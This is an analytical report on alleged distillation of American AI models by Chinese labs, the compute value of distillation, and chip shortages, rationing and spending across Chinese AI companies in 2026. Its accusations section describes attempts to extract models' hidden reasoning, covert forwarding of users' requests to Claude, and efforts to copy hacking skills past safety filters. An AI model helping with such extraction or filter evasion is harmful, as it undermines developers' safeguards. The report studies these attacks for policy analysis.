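Labs routinely distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to improve V3. They can also distill open-weight models whose licences allow it. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American startup Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But the same article notes that OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs that use it have to go through intermediaries or false accounts.

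### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed about 190 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and Claude's response) to five Chinese companies. The periods covered differ greatly, so the table also gives a daily average.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
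| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges produced new answers to copy. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's.

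The numbers were much smaller in February, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges to three labs: 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, payment methods and information attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic holds the records.

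In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, which traced DeepSeek's alleged distillation to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI accused it of training the model on reasoning taken from OpenAI's models.

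OpenAI repeated its accusations against DeepSeek in a February 2026 memo to Congress (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*). On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described another attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence of the connection.

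The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left very little time to use the material in K3, though Moonshot could have used it in K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October.

### The replies, and what each side stands to gain

In late July, after the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the United States had no evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies, and that many American companies distill Chinese models. It rejected the accusations again in September, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026).

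K3 came out only about a month after Claude Fable 5, which is good evidence that it isn't a copy of that model. The timing is much weaker evidence against Moonshot having learned from older models. Anthropic's accusations mostly concern its Opus models, some of which had been on sale for months.

Moonshot had not commented on the allegations by 23 July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In its launch post for K3, the company had credited the model's gains to a new architecture and better data. This doesn't rule out distillation, because "better data" could include text written by other models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled K3 from OpenAI's models (The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

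Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). After an earlier accusation against the company in June, the state-owned Global Times quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic later accused of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

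Both American and Chinese companies have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models and wants tighter chip controls. In *2028* (2026), it also asks Congress to make clear that covert distillation is illegal. If Chinese labs owe their success to American models, that success is a weaker argument against the controls. Chinese companies risk sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July, according to Quartz (2026). Moonshot also has investors to reassure, since it plans to sell shares in Hong Kong (DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026)).

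### How much ability does distillation transfer?

The volume of text is large enough to matter. Lambert assumes that each exchange yields 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that rate, the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot would total 230 billion to 575 billion tokens, and those attributed to Alibaba would total 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns from example answers, used about 20 billion tokens.

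Generating that much text takes little compute by the standards of a frontier lab. If Claude does as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters for each one, the upper figure for Moonshot comes to

2 × 104 billion × 575 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 operations

This is only about 1% of the compute that K3's pre-training probably took, and would be only about 5% if Claude were five times as large. Most of the text's value therefore comes from the training and experiments that made Claude good enough to write it.

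When DeepSeek released R1, it also measured how much a smaller model can gain from training on a stronger model's outputs. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples from R1, and the model solved 73% of the problems in a school mathematics contest. The same model solved only 47% after a long run of reinforcement learning without R1's examples. A stronger model's outputs can clearly substitute for a lot of compute when training a small model. But DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, and a frontier lab is trying to improve a much stronger model than the Qwen one.

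Reinforcement learning is harder to replace with another model's answers at the frontier. A model has to make its own attempts so that training can correct its own mistakes, and generating those attempts uses most of the compute. A lab therefore needs its own chips for this, however many of Claude's answers it has collected.

For this reason, Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks distillation has become less important. He expects it to help most at the start of fine-tuning and when a lab enters a new field, such as advanced physics. He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that developers of open models have had trouble distilling from the strongest ones. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers distillation a very good way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main cause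 of Chinese progress.

SiliconANGLE quotes an argument that if distillation were enough to catch up, other developers could catch up with Z.ai or Moonshot too, by training on their models' outputs. Mistral could have used K3 this way, since its parameters are public, but Mistral's Large 4 came out three months after K3 and scored well below it. This is only suggestive, because Mistral may not have tried.

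Anthropic disagrees, reporting that in its own research, distillation greatly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. But it gives no figures, so readers can't tell how strong the student models were to begin with or how close they came to Claude.

DeepSeek is a good test of how much a lab needs Claude in particular. By February, before DeepSeek released V4, Anthropic had found only 150,000 of its exchanges with Claude. Even at 25,000 tokens each, those would total less than four billion tokens, while DeepSeek pre-trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion. Lambert expected the effect on V4 to be negligible. Unless Anthropic missed some accounts, DeepSeek got within about eight months of the frontier with very little help from Claude, though it may have used other companies' models.

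#### Do distilled models do worse on unfamiliar tests?

Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center think tank, told DW that distillation resembles teaching students to pass tests without fully understanding the subject. The weak results of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on private tests fit that description but could have other causes. K3 also did well on private tests of office tasks.

The effects of distillation may be easier to see in hacking skills, because American companies filter what their models will write about hacking. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because the filters made the answers less useful. It then turned to models with weaker filters. If Moonshot had the same trouble, that could partly explain K3's poor results in cyber tests, though Moonshot may just have put less work into hacking.

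### What a leader is worth to a follower

Anthropic argued in February that Chinese progress doesn't show that export controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The size of that part is unproven, but the reasoning is sound, and it applies to anything a lagging lab learns from a leading one.

Suppose the leading lab uses 100 units of compute a year, 80 on experiments and 20 on training the resulting model. A follower that can skip three quarters of the experiments needs only 40 units to build an equally good model, 20 for experiments and 20 for training. With 40 units a year, it can repeat each year of the leader's progress in a year and stay a few months behind indefinitely. If the leader disappeared, the follower would have to run all the experiments itself, and a year of progress would take it two and a half years.

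These numbers are invented, but they show why a short lag is poor evidence that a lab could manage with little compute if it were alone at the frontier.

Nobody has measured how much longer the lag would be without distillation. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, but it doesn't estimate the two effects separately. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would set Chinese labs back only temporarily, and would mostly affect independent labs, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. The experts' doubts about distillation make a temporary setback the more plausible result of ending distillation alone.

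A lab that follows others would keep some advantages even if it could no longer use the outputs of American models. It knows which results are achievable, and it can learn from published papers which approaches are worth trying. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how models improve with compute) and reasoning models, all of which required a lab to commit to an idea before anyone knew how well it would work.

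Chinese labs also use American models as research assistants. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build practice tasks for reinforcement learning and to study new model designs. This can save researchers time even if Alibaba never trains on Claude's answers, although Chinese labs can increasingly use their own models for such work.

Hiring people from the leading labs is another way to learn what works, but Chinese companies are at a disadvantage here. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

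American companies can limit distillation by keeping their best models private. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. But when a company announces what such a model can do, its competitors still learn that those capabilities are possible.

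## Does the shortage show in serving users more than in training models?

A lab must divide its chips among its final training run, its experiments and serving users. In 2026 several Chinese labs turned customers away or limited their use while continuing to release new models, which suggests that they gave training priority. But the shortage also limits the size of their training runs, and a lab that lacks the capacity to serve users eventually has trouble training too.

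The final training run is harder to cut than experiments or serving. Once a lab has chosen the model's size and the amount of data, the number of operations is fixed, so training with half as many chips takes twice as long. Experiments are more flexible because researchers can run fewer or smaller ones. Serving is the easiest to cut at short notice because a lab can limit use overnight without delaying its next model.

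ChinaTalk estimates that China needs more than three times as many chips for serving users as for training and experiments. Even so, a year of Chinese training and experiments takes more than 100 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for training V3.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China can give a few important projects all the chips they need, but that this leaves it with fewer companies at the frontier, fewer models in training at once and fewer users. He compares chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and can't try as many new products. Heim put America's share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%.

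The prediction about companies has been only partly right. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi have all released strong models, though by late 2026 Moonshot was well ahead of the other open-model developers on the harder version of the Artificial Analysis index.

Chinese labs also give their flagship training runs less compute than American labs do. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, lists xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, a 33-fold difference. Grok 4 was unusually wasteful, but GPT-5, which used about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, still probably took at least five times as much as Kimi K3's pre-training.

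### Dividing a fleet of 50,000 chips

Suppose a lab has the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. It puts 10,000 into a three-month training run, 20,000 into experiments and 20,000 into serving. If the training chips match the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run and work 80% of the time, they complete

10,000 × 343 trillion × 0.80 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

That is about the upper estimate for K3's pre-training. For serving, ChinaTalk assumes roughly 800,000 tokens per H100e per hour, with chips busy 55% of the time:

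20,000 × 24 hours × 0.55 × 800,000 ≈ 211 billion tokens a day

Now suppose the lab has only half as many chips but refuses to delay its training run. It halves its experiments and makes the remaining cuts in serving users.

| | 50,000 H100e | 25,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Experiments | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Serving | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens served per day | 211 billion | 53 billion |
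| Casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day | 211 million | 53 million |
| Or agent tasks per day, at 1 million tokens each | 211,000 | 53,000 |

Losing half the fleet cuts serving by three quarters. If the lab had halved all three uses instead, the training run would have taken six months instead of three, delaying the model's release by the difference. That is a long delay for a lab trying to stay within seven months of the frontier.

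### Reasoning and agents

The last two rows of the table describe the same number of tokens. A chatbot's reply takes a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, while an agent that builds a website may use hundreds of thousands or millions, according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱悄悄上架天猫*. Reasoning also adds tokens to ordinary replies. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it generates 11 times as many tokens as it would have without the reasoning.

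Agents also reread a lot. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its record of the task. If the model reads the whole record at every step, it processes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

although the finished record is only 200,000 tokens long. The key-value cache saves most of the arithmetic. ByteDance's prices give an idea of the saving. It charges 30 yuan per million tokens that Doubao 2.1 Pro writes, 6 yuan for tokens it reads and 1.2 yuan for tokens already in the cache, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). But a cache takes up memory for as long as the operator keeps it, which makes long conversations expensive even when the user types very little.

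These differences make token counts hard to interpret. China used more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). At ChinaTalk's rate, that would keep 26 million H100e busy around the clock, about nine times ChinaTalk's estimate of what China has. Most of those tokens must take much less compute than the rate implies, because they were input, came from a cache or were handled by a small model. The rate may also be too low. The daily totals in the table could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, but the three-quarters loss doesn't depend on the rate.

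### Rationing in 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions three days later. According to the statement reproduced in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026), demand had far exceeded the company's forecast and was close to the limit of its clusters, so it reserved its capacity for current subscribers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models. Some of that slowness may be due to the model's size rather than a lack of chips.

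DeepSeek at first made its shortage worse by cutting prices. It permanently reduced the price of V4 by 75% in May, and by the end of June it had announced a surcharge for busy hours, according to Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. In August it raised prices again, "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The price of a million output tokens from V4 Pro rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 otherwise. If the $0.87 was the result of the 75% cut, the price before May was about $3.48, so the new peak price was only about 14% higher than before the cut, and the off-peak price was still well below that level.

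DeepSeek's peak prices apply from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). These are office hours, so people using the models at work probably account for much of the peak demand.

In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting users of its free app and website. They could no longer resume long conversations after a week without activity, and the company capped messages at about 40,000 characters and limited daily use. Some people reached the daily limit in under two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). Eastmoney's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) describes these as the first real limits on free users, after milder ones in May on repeated requests and file uploads.

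The service had already been unreliable. DeepSeek's status page listed eight incidents between the start of October and mid-November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). One outage on 15 October lasted five hours.

Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% in February to cope with a rapid increase in users, Li and Cash reported for Reuters. It later limited the number of subscriptions, then reopened sales on 31 July after expanding its data centres (吕, 2026, *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*). The new version of its middle plan costs 538 yuan a month, up from 149 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*).

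Z.ai's figures suggest that demand was the main cause. Its cost per token fell by 80% between January and the summer of 2026, but customers used more than 40 times as many tokens, according to Wallstreetcn. The total cost of serving customers therefore rose about eightfold (40 × 0.20). Z.ai also doubled its average API price over the same period, which a company can do when customers want more than it can supply.

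The evidence from Alibaba is more mixed. Its cloud division stopped selling its cheapest coding plan in March and ended renewals in April. But in November, the same day TechNode reported DeepSeek's limits, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with lower API prices.

### Do American labs have the same problem?

The American labs OpenAI and Anthropic have also rationed access, though neither was subject to export controls. OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers for about a month in late 2023, much as Moonshot did with K3, and Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions in August 2025. A popular new model can overwhelm any lab, because demand can double in days and a data centre takes months to build. Limits on a free product, such as DeepSeek's app, which had no paid plan, are even weaker evidence of a chip shortage, because every free user costs the lab money.

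Prices are a slightly better comparison, but they suggest the opposite: Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, more than 12 times V4 Pro's peak price. Anthropic can charge that much partly because its model is better. A high price also reduces demand, so an American lab can be just as short of chips as a Chinese one without turning users away.

Token volumes don't settle the question either.

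| Service | Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | March 2026 | 22 trillion |
| All of China | March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| ByteDance's Doubao models | June 2026 | Over 180 trillion |
| All of China | June 2026 | Over 500 trillion |

The OpenAI figure comes from the 15 billion tokens a minute that Wallstreetcn reports, and the earlier national figure comes from TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). OpenAI's total leaves out ChatGPT, its most popular product, so the table doesn't show that ByteDance serves more tokens than OpenAI. An average Doubao token may also take far less computation than an average OpenAI token. Even among Chinese models, K3 does about eight times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

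Doubao's token volume rose more than tenfold in a year. No Chinese company could have expanded its stock of chips that fast, so most of the extra tokens must have come from serving models more efficiently, using smaller models and leaving chips idle less often.

China also had idle capacity in mid-2026, when its computing facilities were running at 71.4% of capacity, according to government figures in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). This suggests that DeepSeek and Moonshot lacked suitable chips in their own clusters while others in China had chips to spare, although some idle time is normal because demand falls at night.

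ChinaTalk suggests the opposite of Heim's pattern. China could have plenty of compute for serving models and still be slow to train its next ones, because many kinds of chip can serve models, whereas large training runs need the best ones, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that his team knew how to train better models but lacked the compute, according to Yicai's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026). Liang was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage.

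### Letting others do the serving

A lab that publishes its model's parameters doesn't have to serve every user itself, because other companies can run the model too. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the American company Cloudflare began running it on its own chips, according to *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (Cloudflare, 2026). Outside hosts also have limits, and Cloudflare at first offered only a quarter of the model's maximum text length.

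Moonshot could not get this help when it paused K3 subscriptions. It planned to release the parameters by 27 July, so in the first days only Moonshot could serve the model. Even after that, few hosts could run K3 easily, since its 1.4 terabytes of parameters fill the memory of at least 18 H100s, and storing conversations takes more.

Open-weight models can become very popular without using much of their developers' hardware, because other companies can run them. In one week of November, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many hosts, used 59.2 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, more than of any other model and up from 15.8 trillion in mid-September. By late July, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones on the site for 13 weeks in a row, according to Xinhua. But OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because many customers buy directly from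 OpenAI or Anthropic.

The developer loses income when another company serves its model. It also can't raise its own prices as easily, because any host with spare chips can offer the same model for less. And it doesn't see those users' conversations, which would show where the model fails and what people use it for.

Alibaba gets some help from releasing Qwen openly. Developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of the model by March 2026, according to Luong, who argues that wide use leads to improvements and then to still wider use. Alibaba can study those versions, but they don't replace records of what users asked and where the model went wrong. Luong doesn't settle whether Chinese labs released their models openly as a strategy or because they lacked compute.

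### How serving capacity affects the next model

A lab also needs its serving chips for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at each practice task. Heim criticizes the US government for letting China buy the H20 for so long, partly because such chips help labs build reasoning models.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 practice problems and its model makes 64 attempts at each, using 20,000 tokens per attempt. The total is 128 billion tokens, which the 20,000 serving chips in the earlier example could generate in about 15 hours. If the problems are agent tasks that take 500,000 tokens per attempt, the total rises to 3.2 trillion. The larger fleet's 20,000 serving chips would then need 15 days, and the smaller fleet's 5,000 would need about 60, while serving no users. A lab that cut its serving chips to protect its training run would then have too few for the next stage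 of training. It would face the same problem in generating synthetic data, the model-written text that labs use to train later models.

Serving users also helps pay for the next model. Z.ai earned a gross margin of 24.6% on its API business in the first half of 2026, so about a quarter of what those customers paid was left for research, chips and other costs. A lab that turns customers away loses that money and the chance to learn from how they use its models.

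DeepSeek seems less worried about this than its competitors. Liang has called some of today's commercial opportunities "sesame seeds" beside the long-term goal of artificial general intelligence, according to Yicai. The company reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan from investors in October, so it can pay for more chips before earning the money from users. It still introduced the limits on free users a month later, because buying and installing chips takes longer than that, and export controls restrict which chips it can buy.

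## Do Chinese firms with large cloud fleets do better than startups with few chips?

Comparing Chinese companies with each other avoids some of the problems of comparing them with American ones, because they all face the same export rules and hire from the same pool of researchers. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu run large cloud or internet businesses and have large fleets of chips, while the startups DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have far fewer. The four big companies aren't well ahead of the startups in model quality, so fleet size doesn't decide who builds the best models.

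### What two startups could afford

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they had to publish accounts. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) based its headline on the listings. MiniMax's full-year figures for 2025 give a much lower ratio, with an adjusted loss of $250 million, about three times its revenue of $79 million (Fortune, 2026).

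The accounts set a ceiling on how many chips the startups could have used. MiniMax's revenue and loss together imply costs of about $329 million. If the company had spent all of that on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it could have kept this many running all year:

$329 million ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 19,000 H100s

The same calculation for Z.ai's research budget of $472 million gives about 27,000 chips. The real numbers must be much lower for both companies, because they also pay salaries. However, Z.ai's figure leaves out the chips that serve its customers.

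Z.ai needed few chips of its own to serve customers in 2025. Private installations for clients such as banks and government agencies brought in 73.7% of its revenue that year, according to 张's summary of an Epoch AI report, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. That share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026 as Z.ai moved towards cloud services, which run on chips that Z.ai has to obtain itself. MiniMax's consumer apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only about 6% of them paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%.

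### Eight companies side by side

The table combines company results with outside estimates, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Alibaba's spending comes from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Tencent's comes from 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) and Caixin Global (2026), which also gives Baidu's. ByteDance's figure is planned spending that Bloomberg reported, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. The revenue column uses the Epoch AI estimates in Zhang's summary, which leave out Tencent and Baidu. Three of the companies have reported scores, all from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index.

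| Company | Money | Known chips and overseas capacity | AI revenue a year | Recent model and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 | Oracle's cluster in Johor; perhaps 123,000 H100e in Inner Mongolia | $4 billion | Doubao 2.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | $17.6 billion of capital spending, April to September 2026 | Its own T-Head chips; Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia | $2.4 billion | Qwen4-Max |
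| Tencent | $20 billion of capital spending, April to September 2026 | 37,500 H100e rented from a Japanese company, among others | – | Hy4 |
| Baidu | $1.7 billion of capital spending, April to June 2026 | Its own Kunlunxin chips | – | Ernie series |
| DeepSeek | Reportedly raised $15.7 billion in October 2026 | 10,000 A100s and at least 2,048 H800s; 160,000 Ascends planned | $1 billion | V4.1 Flash: 32 |
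| Moonshot | Valued at $50 billion in August 2026 | Unknown | $1 billion | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |
| Z.ai | $472 million of research spending in 2025 | Under 27,000 H100e for research in 2025 | $1.8 billion | GLM-5.3: 32 |
| MiniMax | About $329 million of costs in 2025 | Under 19,000 H100e in 2025 | $0.8 billion | MiniMax series |

The revenue figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access, not all their AI revenue. Moonshot's valuation comes from 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). It gives an idea of how much the company could raise, but it isn't money Moonshot can spend.

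### Startups at the front

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro took that place in the spring of 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out in June, according to CAISI, and Moonshot went ahead again in July with K3. If each new leader had been equally likely to come from either group, four startups in a row would have had a probability of

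(1/2)^4 = 1/16

That isn't very strong evidence. A lab that leads once is more likely to lead again, so the four cases aren't independent. The four startups are also in the comparison because they did well, and most of China's many other AI startups never came near the frontier.

The testing method may also favour startups. CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Startups usually release the weights of their best models, but Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, so a ranking of open-weight models leaves out some of the big companies' strongest work.

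Epoch AI scored Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max at 145.3 and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 Thinking at 145.1, a difference equal to about six days of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153, so Alibaba could have been clearly ahead or clearly behind. The safest reading is that in late 2025 Moonshot, a startup, had matched a company with many times its hardware.

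Moonshot also seems to have used less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 operations, a little over a quarter of Luong's figure for Qwen3-Max.

By November 2026 Tencent may have caught up as well. In its third-quarter results, Tencent described Hy4 as one of China's top models and said that at launch it ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena. Tencent chose which ranking to quote, so the claim needs support from other tests.

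### Why the big fleets haven't produced a clear lead

A cloud company can use only part of its fleet for its own models. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 53% in the third quarter of 2026, and 饶 attributes the growth partly to AI labs training and serving their models, and to demand from carmakers, banks and biotech firms. Tencent devoted more of its compute to model services and chip rental, and its rental income rose by over 30%, according to 智东西. Tencent's WorkBuddy assistant alone handles more than 100 trillion tokens a day for about ten million users.

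DeepSeek, by contrast, puts over 70% of its compute into training, according to 张. With invented numbers for the fleets, this is enough to cancel a sixfold difference in size:

cloud company: 300,000 H100e × 10% for its own models = 30,000

startup: 50,000 H100e × 70% for its own models = 35,000

The two groups also use some of the same chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* describes the AI labs as major consumers of the big cloud companies' compute. When a startup rents chips that Alibaba bought, the purchase counts towards Alibaba's capital spending, but the chips help train the startup's model. Some of the startups' apparent success with few chips therefore depends on chips they rent from other companies.

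ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba hold the largest known overseas data-centre contracts, so renting abroad probably widens the gap in compute between large cloud firms and startups.

The big companies may also be trying to build models that are cheap to run rather than the most capable ones they could train. About 380 million people use ByteDance's Doubao app each month, 170 million use Alibaba's and 130 million use DeepSeek's, according to 张. Most of them pay nothing, so each company has a strong reason to prefer the cheaper model. Alibaba's AI lab and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the third quarter, and the company blamed part of the wider loss on the cost of serving Qwen users. There is little direct evidence that the big companies are hiding much better models.

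Talent is harder to judge. Researchers can move between ByteDance and DeepSeek, and they may do so for chips to run their experiments, more interesting work or better pay. An outsider can't tell whether a lab's good researchers made its models good or joined because the models already were.

Among the startups, the lab that used the most compute has the best model. Kimi K3 probably took more pre-training compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 14 points above the models from Z.ai and DeepSeek in the table. DeepSeek's entry is a small model, which makes the difference look larger. Chips and results may be only weakly related because a company's total fleet is only weakly related to the compute that goes into its best model. Eight companies, with training figures for only some of them, are too few to be sure.

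### Chips or money?

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Rhodium Group expects China's capital spending on AI to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), about 17% of the roughly $800 billion it estimates for American data centres. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global. It expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend over $785 billion in 2026.

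China's share of the chips is not much smaller than its share of the spending. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate puts China at about 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States at 72%, so China has about 14% as much as the United States. These figures might suggest that lack of money explains the whole gap.

Low spending is a rival explanation for the gap, but it can also result from the controls, because a company can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it. Rhodium Group attributes a fall in Tencent's capital spending in 2025 to its difficulty in obtaining AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times as much as a year earlier.

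Buildings and electricity don't seem to be the main obstacle. China had 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, more than half of the United States' 52, according to International Energy Agency figures in Caixin Global, though these include data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November that changing rules on compute around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for data centres and total investment. He expects cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% next year, partly because of the new export rules. According to *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026), the company's plan for 20 gigawatts of capacity may shrink until its own chips are ready. Chip supply seems to limit Alibaba more than money does, but Wu also had a financial reason to slow down. The company's free cash flow, the cash left after running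 the business and paying for investment, was minus 34.5 billion yuan in that quarter.

Money was probably the tighter limit for the startups in 2025, and chips in the second half of 2026. The leading startups raised only about 9 billion yuan in 2025, then 179 billion (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 鞭牛士. Z.ai alone raised over 30 billion yuan by selling shares, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Yet Moonshot had to turn away subscribers in July, and DeepSeek limited its free users in November. Chip supply may not fully explain these limits, because it takes months to turn new money into a working data centre even where chips are freely on sale.

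### A tenth of the revenue

Investors won't pay for chips indefinitely unless AI brings in revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The six companies' figures in the table add up to $11 billion a year, compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

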